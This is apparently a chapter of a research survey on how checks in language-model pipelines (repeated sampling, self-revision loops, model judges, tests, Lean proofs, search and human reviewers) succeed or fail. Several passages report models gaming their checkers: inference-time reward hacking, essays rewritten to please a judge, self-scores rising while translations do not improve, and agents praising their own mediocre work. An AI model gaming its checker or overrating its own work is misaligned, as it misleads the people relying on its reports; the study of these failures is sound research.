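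Among the programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried, because GPT-4o's first attempts were correct more often than their accepted programs.

The team then scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. For some models, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong programs grew slowly with the number of draws, so when the penalty was low, many more draws were worthwhile. The team also assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program, an advantage most checkers lack.

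*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses "false positive rate" differently from Stroebl and colleagues, which makes its results seem to contradict their finding about weaker models. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while the later paper measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. It found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, and it presents this as a replication. A strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them pass the tests. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these rates would make about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong and only 3% of the strong model's.

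Late acceptances are also risky in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-mark solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. When the first accepted solution to a problem came on the second attempt, it was wrong 28% of the time. The error rate was 35% when it came on the third or fourth attempt and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. Two model judges that re-marked solutions found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the last group, so a team that relied on them would have underestimated the risk.

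A pipeline can instead draw a fixed number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that quality rises and then falls as the number of draws grows, because a larger pool contains more unusual answers that score well for the wrong reasons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the checker's score keeps rising. The result depends on how well the checker ranks the answers it scores highest. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, choosing by a score that combined many checkers gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500 but only 43% of the time on GPQA, where a single judge call used to accept or reject did better.

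#### Which questions deserve another attempt

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows why giving the hardest questions the most attempts can waste a budget shared by many questions. If the generator solves a question with probability *p* on each draw, the chance that the tenth draw is its first success is *p*(1 − *p*)⁹, which is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 3.9% when *p* is 10% and 0.9% when *p* is 1%. The best plan gives most attempts to questions of medium difficulty and none to hopeless ones. Crowdsourcing researchers had reached the same rule when they set aside highly ambiguous items to save money. Still, at least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey of how language-model systems divide up computation give the hardest items the most attempts.

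Following the rule requires knowing which questions are hopeless. When Bae used a related model's past success rates on the same problems, the share of problems solved in the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without those success rates, none of the methods did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn. Even with them, the gain nearly disappeared if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

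### Revising from the checker's critique

Drawing again throws away whatever was good in the rejected answer. In a revision loop, the generator keeps its draft and changes it in response to a critique. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced an influential version in which one model does everything:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt asks it for feedback that points to particular parts of the draft and proposes a change.
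3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in the context.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the feedback signals that the work is finished, or for at most four rounds. It returns the last draft.

For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, the feedback might be that the loop is slow and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 would be faster.

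With GPT-4, the loop raised the share of texts that included every required word from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it sped up from 27% to 36%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The gain in accuracy exceeded five percentage points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

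Specific feedback worked best. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it succeeded 43% of the time with specific feedback, 31% with general feedback and never without feedback. There are reasons for some caution about the gains on writing tasks. On the required-words task, Huang and colleagues later got better texts from one better-written prompt than ChatGPT had produced by revising. GPT-4 also judged some of the comparisons between drafts, so the same model could help produce a revision and then assess it.

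### Scores that rise while the work does not

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed revision loops for up to ten rounds. Six models translated sentences from four languages into English, scored their own translations and revised them. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. *Self-bias* was the model's average score minus the true score, both on a scale from −25 to 0.

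In one example, a Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Its two revisions kept the mistake and changed little besides "he added", which became "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11.

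A graduate student scored 50 of the Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds:

| | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any of the models' translations. The translations did score higher for fluency on an automatic measure, so the loop was improving the English without correcting the meaning.

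Self-bias can grow without a model favoring its own work more, because a program that keeps only revisions with higher scores also keeps those that the model has overrated by chance. Xu and colleagues saw similar growth without any revision. When Mixtral chose the best of its own translations by its own scores, self-bias rose from 12.4 with one candidate to 18.5 with 32. Whatever the cause, the rising score was not evidence that the translations were getting better. The translations did improve when a feedback model with access to a reference translation pointed out the errors.

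#### Writing for the judge

A generator can also adapt to its checker during the loop, without further training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one model both scored each essay against a set of criteria and rewrote it. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria without knowing which round they came from.

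With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When the same model read each essay in a new call, without the history of the loop, it gave scores close to the human ones.

The gap was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and not statistically significant when one was given more than the other. The team suspects that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. The experiment used few essays and two old models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, but it still supports a simple precaution. A developer can have a fresh model call score the first and last drafts, and distrust the loop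 if only its own judge scores the last draft higher.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an account by one of its engineers of a pipeline that builds whole applications. The engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and so had a separate agent check it.

A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then builds one feature at a time. Before writing code for each feature, it proposes what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. For one part of a game-making program, the agreed proposal had 27 criteria.

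When the feature is ready, the evaluator opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the underlying data and program interfaces. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each of which has a minimum mark. If any mark is below its minimum, the feature fails and the generator receives a detailed list of faults.

The first evaluators were poor. They found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially. The engineer read their logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. After several rounds of this, the grading was reasonable, but the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

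The engineer had the pipeline and a single agent each build the game-making program, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the player's input. The pipeline's program made playable games, though one level had a wall that the player could not get past. The pipeline cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

With the newer Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the feature-by-feature stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks that the generator now handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything.

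These are specific faults anyone could confirm by opening the program, so the account is good evidence that such an evaluator can catch real errors. It cannot show how much the evaluator contributed to the better game maker, because the pipeline also had a planner, a far more ambitious specification and over 20 times the budget. The engineer does not report what the single agent would have produced with the same money. The engineer wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator to match their own judgement and then assessed the results, but gives no count of the faults the evaluator missed or wrongly reported.

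*MACGen* (2026) tested a pipeline in which GPT-4o writes secure code, with and without a reviewer. Adding the reviewer to the plain generator raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 50.4% to 62.2%. When the pipeline already had a planner and a security adviser, the reviewer raised it only from 68.1% to 70.6%. All of these scores are multiples of 1/119, which suggests that the test set had 119 tasks and that the second gain was just three more successful programs. A checker's value therefore depends on what the rest of the pipeline already prevents. It also changes with the model, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a pipeline for generating robot tasks, concludes that developers must show the value of such scaffolding again after every change.

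### When to stop a loop

Most revision loops stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes stopping when the text no longer changes and its quality score no longer improves. This uses fewer model calls on easy tasks, but it relies on a score that may be wrong.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, base the decision on what a revision is likely to do. (This is not the team that had students rebuild crowd pipelines.) Write α for the chance that a revision fixes a wrong draft, β for the chance that it spoils a correct one, and *b* for the probability that the current draft is correct. One more revision changes that probability by:

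(1 − *b*)α − *b*β

The change is positive only when *b* is below α/(α + β). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repair rate of 41% and damage rate of 7.5% from CorrectBench, the threshold would be 85%. In the example with 1,000 questions, an answer that the checker accepts is 84% likely to be correct, so revising it would gain almost nothing. A rejected answer is only 28% likely to be correct, and revising it would raise that to 55%.

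The team tested the stopping rule on small models, mostly with deliberately mismatched prompts that made revisions harmful. On school mathematics, five compulsory revisions cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. With the stopping rule, accuracy was 72.2%, not clearly better than keeping the first drafts. Under favourable conditions, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the stopping rule reached 84.5%, so the rule mainly protects against harm.

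A better checker did not help when revisions were compulsory whatever its verdict. In one test, the checker's Youden's *J* was about 0.8, but the revisions still reduced accuracy from 73% to 10%. The stopping rule needs a checker that can tell good drafts from bad. With a Llama checker whose *J* was only 0.03, the rule stopped revision at the wrong point, and accuracy fell from 80% to 22%.

For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the best draft so far instead of the latest one. Eight checks vote on each draft, and a new draft replaces the old one only if it gets at least five more votes. This kept accuracy at 79% with the Llama checker. Under the favourable conditions accuracy reached 81%, so the rule roughly halved the improvement that five revisions would otherwise have brought.

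## Checks that depend on something outside the model

Many of the correction loops that worked had help from outside the model, such as an answer key, a reference translation or a browser for trying out the application. A *grounded check* is a check whose result depends on something outside the model. The test is whether that result could contradict the model even if the model were certain. If a model approves a faulty program in every call, regardless of how the prompt is worded or who appears to be the author, another review by that model cannot expose the fault. A Python interpreter will still stop at an undefined variable.

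The same check can be grounded for one property and not for another. The interpreter can contradict the belief that a program runs, but not the belief that it does what the user wanted. It therefore helps to sort these checks by what the model still controls:

| Check | What the model still controls | What the result can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program or format rule | Only the output | Whether the output has one particular property |
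| Existing test suite | Only the output | Whether the code gives the expected results on the tested inputs |
| Tests the model writes | The inputs and the expected results | Whether the code does what the model expected |
| Retrieved document | The search query and the reading of the result | Whether the claim fits the source, if the model reads it correctly |
| Proof checker | The proof, and often the formal statement | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement |

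The length check in the rebuilt Soylent belongs in the first row, since a model's confidence cannot make a long passage short.

### CRITIC with and without its tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave models tools for checking their own answers. For factual questions, their method works as follows:

1. The model reasons step by step and drafts an answer.
2. A prompt asks what is wrong with the answer, and the model writes a search query.
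3. A program runs the query on Google, opens the top page and copies up to 400 characters from it into the context. The model can search several times.
4. The model writes a critique and a corrected answer.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to three rounds, and stops early if two corrections in a row leave the answer unchanged.

For mathematics, the model writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns either an error message or the program's final value. For offensive text, the tool is Perspective, a service that scores toxicity and returns results such as "39% toxicity of insult".

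The team also ran the same prompts without the tools. On factual questions, this meant that the model wrote its own evidence in place of the search results. These are ChatGPT's percentages of correct answers:

| | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
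| HotpotQA, factual questions | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, mathematics | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, mathematics with tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

The search engine accounted for most of the improvement on the factual questions. In mathematics, the interpreter added only one or two points to what the model achieved by revising alone. That is less than the paper's emphasis on external feedback would suggest, but it makes sense. An interpreter can show that a program crashed or what value it returned, but not whether that value answers the question.

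The toxicity results look stronger. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text fell from 19% to 4% with Perspective, and rose to 22% without it. However, Perspective also scored the final texts, so the experiment shows that a model can revise its writing to score better on Perspective, but not necessarily that people would find the writing less offensive.

### One misreading in both the code and the tests

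Running a test is less independent than it looks if the model also decides what the right output is. Suppose a user wants a function that turns a number of seconds into "hours, minutes and seconds as needed", meaning that it should leave out any unit that is zero. The model takes this to mean that all three units should always appear, and writes both the code and the tests on that assumption:

| Seconds | The code returns | The model's test expects | The user's test expects |
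|---|---|---|---|
| 3,725 | 1h 2m 5s | 1h 2m 5s | 1h 2m 5s |
| 3,600 | 1h 0m 0s | 1h 0m 0s | 1h |
| 60 | 0h 1m 0s | 0h 1m 0s | 1m |

The model's tests all pass, as would a hundred more based on the same interpretation, but the user's tests fail on the last two rows.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports a real case much like this one. One model wrote a duration function from a short request that did not mention zeros, and another wrote tests from the same request. The tests wrongly required "1h 0m 0s", so the repair loop pushed the code towards that output, and none of the final programs was correct. When the tester also had the rule about zeros, all the final programs were correct.

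Their main experiment used eight small Python tasks whose requests left out an edge case, such as what to do when a lower limit is above the upper one. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs, 30 of which had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests, without access to the code:

| What the tester received | Bugs caught, out of 30 | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 | 38% |
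| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 | 42% |
| The request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 | 60% |
| The request and a list of the rules | 30 | 100% |

Without any tests, 38% of the programs were correct, so tests based on the request alone made no improvement. Giving the tester the rules as an ordinary paragraph worked almost as well as giving it the list, and it caught 27 bugs. When the tester was asked to plan its tests but wasn't given the rules, it caught only two, so the benefit evidently came from the information in the rules.

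Wrong tests also reject correct code. On three trickier tasks, the edge-case tests rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while the rule-based tests never did. In a further experiment that used Python's standard library to define correctness, the edge-case tests did so in 68% of checks.

The size of these gains depends on the study's design. Haeri and Ghelichi chose requests with rules missing, so a tester without the rules had to guess them. The model that wrote the code did not have the rules either, and a developer with a list of them would presumably give it to both the tester and the model writing the code. On eight algorithmic tasks with clear requirements, the models' 45 valid programs contained no bugs for tests to catch.

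### Tests written after the code

A model that writes tests with the code in its context can copy the code's mistakes into the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept faulty programs that ran without crashing, preferring those whose faults the benchmark's own tests rarely exposed. The models then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new call with only the task description.

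Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description alone caught 25%. Adding the description made no significant difference once a tester had the code, which suggests that the tester took its expected results mainly from the code. Testers with the code still caught fewer faults than those with only the description, even when asked to reason first or to verify their tests afterwards. With the verification step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone but caught fewer faults.

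The tests based on the description caught more faults than the others, even though in many cases they triggered faulty behaviour less frequently. The other tests apparently reached the bug but expected the wrong output. The description-based tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses are due to the choice of hard cases, but a model that misread a description while coding may misread it again in a new call.

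Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem with real bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, once from the buggy version and once from the corrected one. The team ran every test on both versions:

| Version in the tester's prompt | Tests that pass only on the buggy code | Tests that pass only on the corrected code |
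|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Corrected | 0.5% | 8.5% |

A tester with access to the buggy code was more likely to write a test that passed only if the bug was present than one that exposed the bug. For example, one method was supposed to compare two pieces of text, but it treated "abc" and "abc" as different if the two were stored as different Java types. The resulting test passed only if the method treated them as different.

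A developer does not have the corrected version, but the model can first describe what the method is meant to do and then write tests from that description without seeing the code. On average, this raised the number of methods with at least one test that caught the bug from 45 to 73. The number rose only to 52 when the prompt included the code as well as the description. The description can still carry over the bug, because the model that writes it has read the buggy code.

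Model-written tests are often wrong, too. *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) reports that between 60% and 73% of generated test cases were correct. If each test has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, a correct program will pass ten tests only 3% of the time. A pipeline can instead rank programs by the share of tests they pass, which works if most tests are right and the wrong ones do not all accept the same mistake.

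#### Whether agents benefit from writing tests

It is less clear that model-written tests help at all on larger tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote new test files for 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%.

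Those models differ in many other ways, so the team also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. The agents followed the new instruction on only 37% to 93% of the issues, depending on the model, which would dilute any effect. They could also run the projects' existing tests or try out code without saving a test file.

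The files contained more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one. Printing a value helps an agent find out what the code does, but the agent still has to judge whether the value is right.

### Code that passes people's tests

A project's own test suite does not depend on the model's reading of the task, but it covers only what its authors thought to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They decided whether to accept each patch and gave their main reason for each rejection.

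When maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. To account for this disagreement, METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

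Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, and better tests might have caught those. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could normally respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models from late 2026.

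Test suites can also reject good patches. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may require details that are missing from the task description. METR ran a small check on 27 issues, and for one of them maintainers accepted a patch that the tests had rejected. That rate is low, but the tests came from SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had already screened them for this fault.

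### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly models have taken over writing this code. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing once took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

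A model's confidence has no effect on whether Lean accepts a step. If the proof has a gap, the check fails. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, but its check of a proof is still far more dependable than a model's. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

*Xena's …and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to say that no natural numbers do. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

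That mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement. A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point:

- The correct version says that there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every point *y*.
- With the order reversed, it says that for every point *y* there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

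The reversed version is trivially true, because *x* can be the same point as *y*. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a careless reader might think the real theorem had been proved.

Automatic translation can fail more crudely. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists faulty outputs that one system produced during development, all of which compiled: an empty file, a definition consisting only of the word "True", a correct definition with no theorem after it, a definition with a placeholder inside, and a theorem missing half its statement. Each time the developers added a safeguard, the next kind of failure got past it.

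#### OpenAI's theorems and their Lean files

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with code had Lean files that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that every Lean file covered the paper's main theorem, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result.

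Reading the formal statement is sometimes a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that these definitions are right. Presumably, if the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false. That reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too broad, since a longer list is easier to prove complete.

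A Lean proof also may not follow the same argument as the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two proofs do not correspond. The formal theorem is proved either way, but if the paper is right, the Lean check does not show that the written argument is correct.

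Even a faithful statement can address a different question from the one people cared about. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seemed to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

A pipeline can have a model act as a judge and compare the formal statement with the original, condition by condition. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), the judge labels each condition as a match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. Replacing "*x* is at least 0" with "*x* is greater than 0" counts as major, because it assumes more than the problem does. Comparing individual conditions narrows the judge's task, but the judge is still a model and may misread the problem in the same way as the translator. The original can also be flawed. Of the 227 textbook statements collected for *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 18 were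 false as written or had lost necessary context.

### Finding a source and reading it correctly

A search engine can return a page that contradicts the model, but the model chooses the query and interprets the result. The figures from *CRITIC* show how much can go wrong along the way. In a separate run, Gou and colleagues used an answer key to apply corrections only where the first answer was wrong. Comparing this run with the ordinary one gives the number of answers that ChatGPT repaired and spoiled per 100 questions:

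| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 17.8 | 7.6 |
| TriviaQA | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| HotpotQA | 11.6 | 4.0 |

On TriviaQA, the damage cancelled out almost three quarters of the repairs, even though the model had search results to work from. (The scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, so some of the "spoiled" answers may only have been reworded.)

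These totals do not show whether the search failed to find a useful page or the model misread a good one. The two faults need different remedies, and a team can test for them separately. To test the search, a person can read a sample of the retrieved passages and judge whether each one settles the claim. To test the reading, the team can give the checker passages known to settle the claim, so any remaining errors must come from misreading.

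Either step can fail while the other works. In the medical-image experiment, small models often gave the wrong verdict even when the prompt contained the deciding coordinate. In the Chain-of-Verification example about Texas, the draft's claim was about annexation, but the search would return the correct year of secession, so the checker would have a reliable source for the wrong fact. Both problems affect the search-based fact-checkers that researchers have compared with human ones.

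A source can also be wrong or out of date. *CRITIC* took its evidence from a short extract of the top search result, which leaves little chance of noticing that other pages disagree.

### Tasks with no outside check

Many of the tasks people give models have no outside check of this kind. No program can determine whether a summary emphasises the right points or whether a plan is wise. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but usually too late for the pipeline to use the result.

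A short program can still check parts of such work, such as whether every quotation and number in a summary occurs in the source. A failure shows a definite fault, or at least something a person should look at, but the check doesn't detect omissions from the summary.

Another partial substitute is to test a property that any correct answer must have. For example, encoding and then decoding any message should return the original. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write such tests from the request alone, and the tests caught 28 of the 30 bugs. But two of the 15 sets of tests also rejected a correct program because they treated "IIII" as an invalid Roman numeral. The rules for that task allowed it, although many people would consider it invalid.

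The remaining option is for someone who knows the requirements to write them down before the check. The result then depends on how complete the list is. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 bugs, although every remaining test was correct.

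## Model checkers compared with independent human verifiers

A person who knows what a summary is for can judge whether it emphasises the right points, which no short program can do. Developers also use human checkers because they assume a human check is independent of the model's work. Its independence depends on what the person knows, what they look at and whether they have a reason to approve the draft.

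### What makes a check independent

A verifier has separate knowledge if they learned the subject from sources other than the generator's training text. They have separate evidence if they look at something the generator did not have, such as the patient, the signed contract or the running program. They have no stake in the draft if they lose nothing by rejecting it.

Human experts usually have some knowledge that is independent of the model's, although people and models pick up many misconceptions from the same books and websites. Whether experts also have independent evidence depends on what the pipeline shows them. A doctor who reads only a model's summary of a patient's record can tell whether the summary is plausible, but not whether it leaves out an allergy.

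People, like models, tend to favor their own work. All eight model judges that Ansari and colleagues tested ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did, and the programmers whom McAleese and colleagues paid to review code typically overrated their own reviews. McAleese's team therefore barred the programmers from rating their own work in its evaluations, as Soylent had done with its voters. Someone who did not write the draft may still want to approve it for other reasons, such as finishing a queue on time.

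A human check also loses independence if the person asks a model for help, as many crowd workers and some experts now do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One confirmed a reviewer's complaint about a paper's code and noted that they had checked it with Claude Code.

### How many errors people find

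Experts miss most planted errors even when they take their time. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which 607 peer reviewers received reports of medical trials with nine major errors added. They found 2.6 on average, or 29%. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each of the three reports, and the highest average for any report was about three errors. These counts may slightly understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may not list the others.

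Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* cites a trial in which reviewers spent almost two hours on each manuscript. It also pools four trials of training, mentoring and feedback for reviewers and finds no clear improvement in their reports.

Doctors did about as well as the peer reviewers, though on a different task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

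Skilled people also have lapses unrelated to difficulty. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a way of transcribing historical documents, one annotator accidentally left every field of an entry blank, although the models had already captured part of it. Fatigue may make such lapses more common, but none of these studies measured it.

### Deference to a confident answer

The physicians and peer reviewers had to find errors in someone else's text. A person who checks a model's answer often also has to avoid being swayed by it, and seeing the answer can make them worse at a task they would otherwise do well.

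*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
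|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a useful product would be, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

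Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations.

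The average understates the effect of the misleading cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the 11.6-point gap came entirely from the other three cases, where it must have been about 23 points. It was probably larger still among physicians who read the bad advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, both groups had advice, so the trial does not show how either would have done without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-advice baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below it. The same review notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check, which is when a pipeline most needs independent judgment.

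People can do better when they know to be suspicious. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers scored teaching videos, first alone and then with a model's scores in view. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and had told the teachers only that the assistant could be wrong. The teachers' agreement ratings distinguished the altered scores from the sound ones with an AUROC of 0.77. This is well above chance, but errors that large should be hard to overlook.

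The kind of help people get also affects how well they check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked model answers against documents. Retrieved passages and model-written explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. The passages worked better because they gave people evidence instead of another argument for the answer.

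False reassurance also affects model checkers. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check nine figures in short briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, it let none through.

### OpenAI's model critics for code

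In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that two kinds of critic from the GPT-4 family, a specially trained model and an ordinary ChatGPT model, caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per review.

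This is strong evidence, because the bugs were known in advance and chosen so that a model critic would sometimes miss them. After reading the human reviews, the team attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. The team acknowledged that a specialist with more time might have beaten the critic, but a company that hires ordinary reviewers can expect results like the contractors'.

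The team also gave contractors a review that already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. On naturally occurring bugs, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than reviews by people alone. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added them, so they were mostly filtering the critic's list rather than reviewing the code independently. They might have found more of what the critic missed if they had reviewed the code before seeing its comments, but the experiment did not test that.

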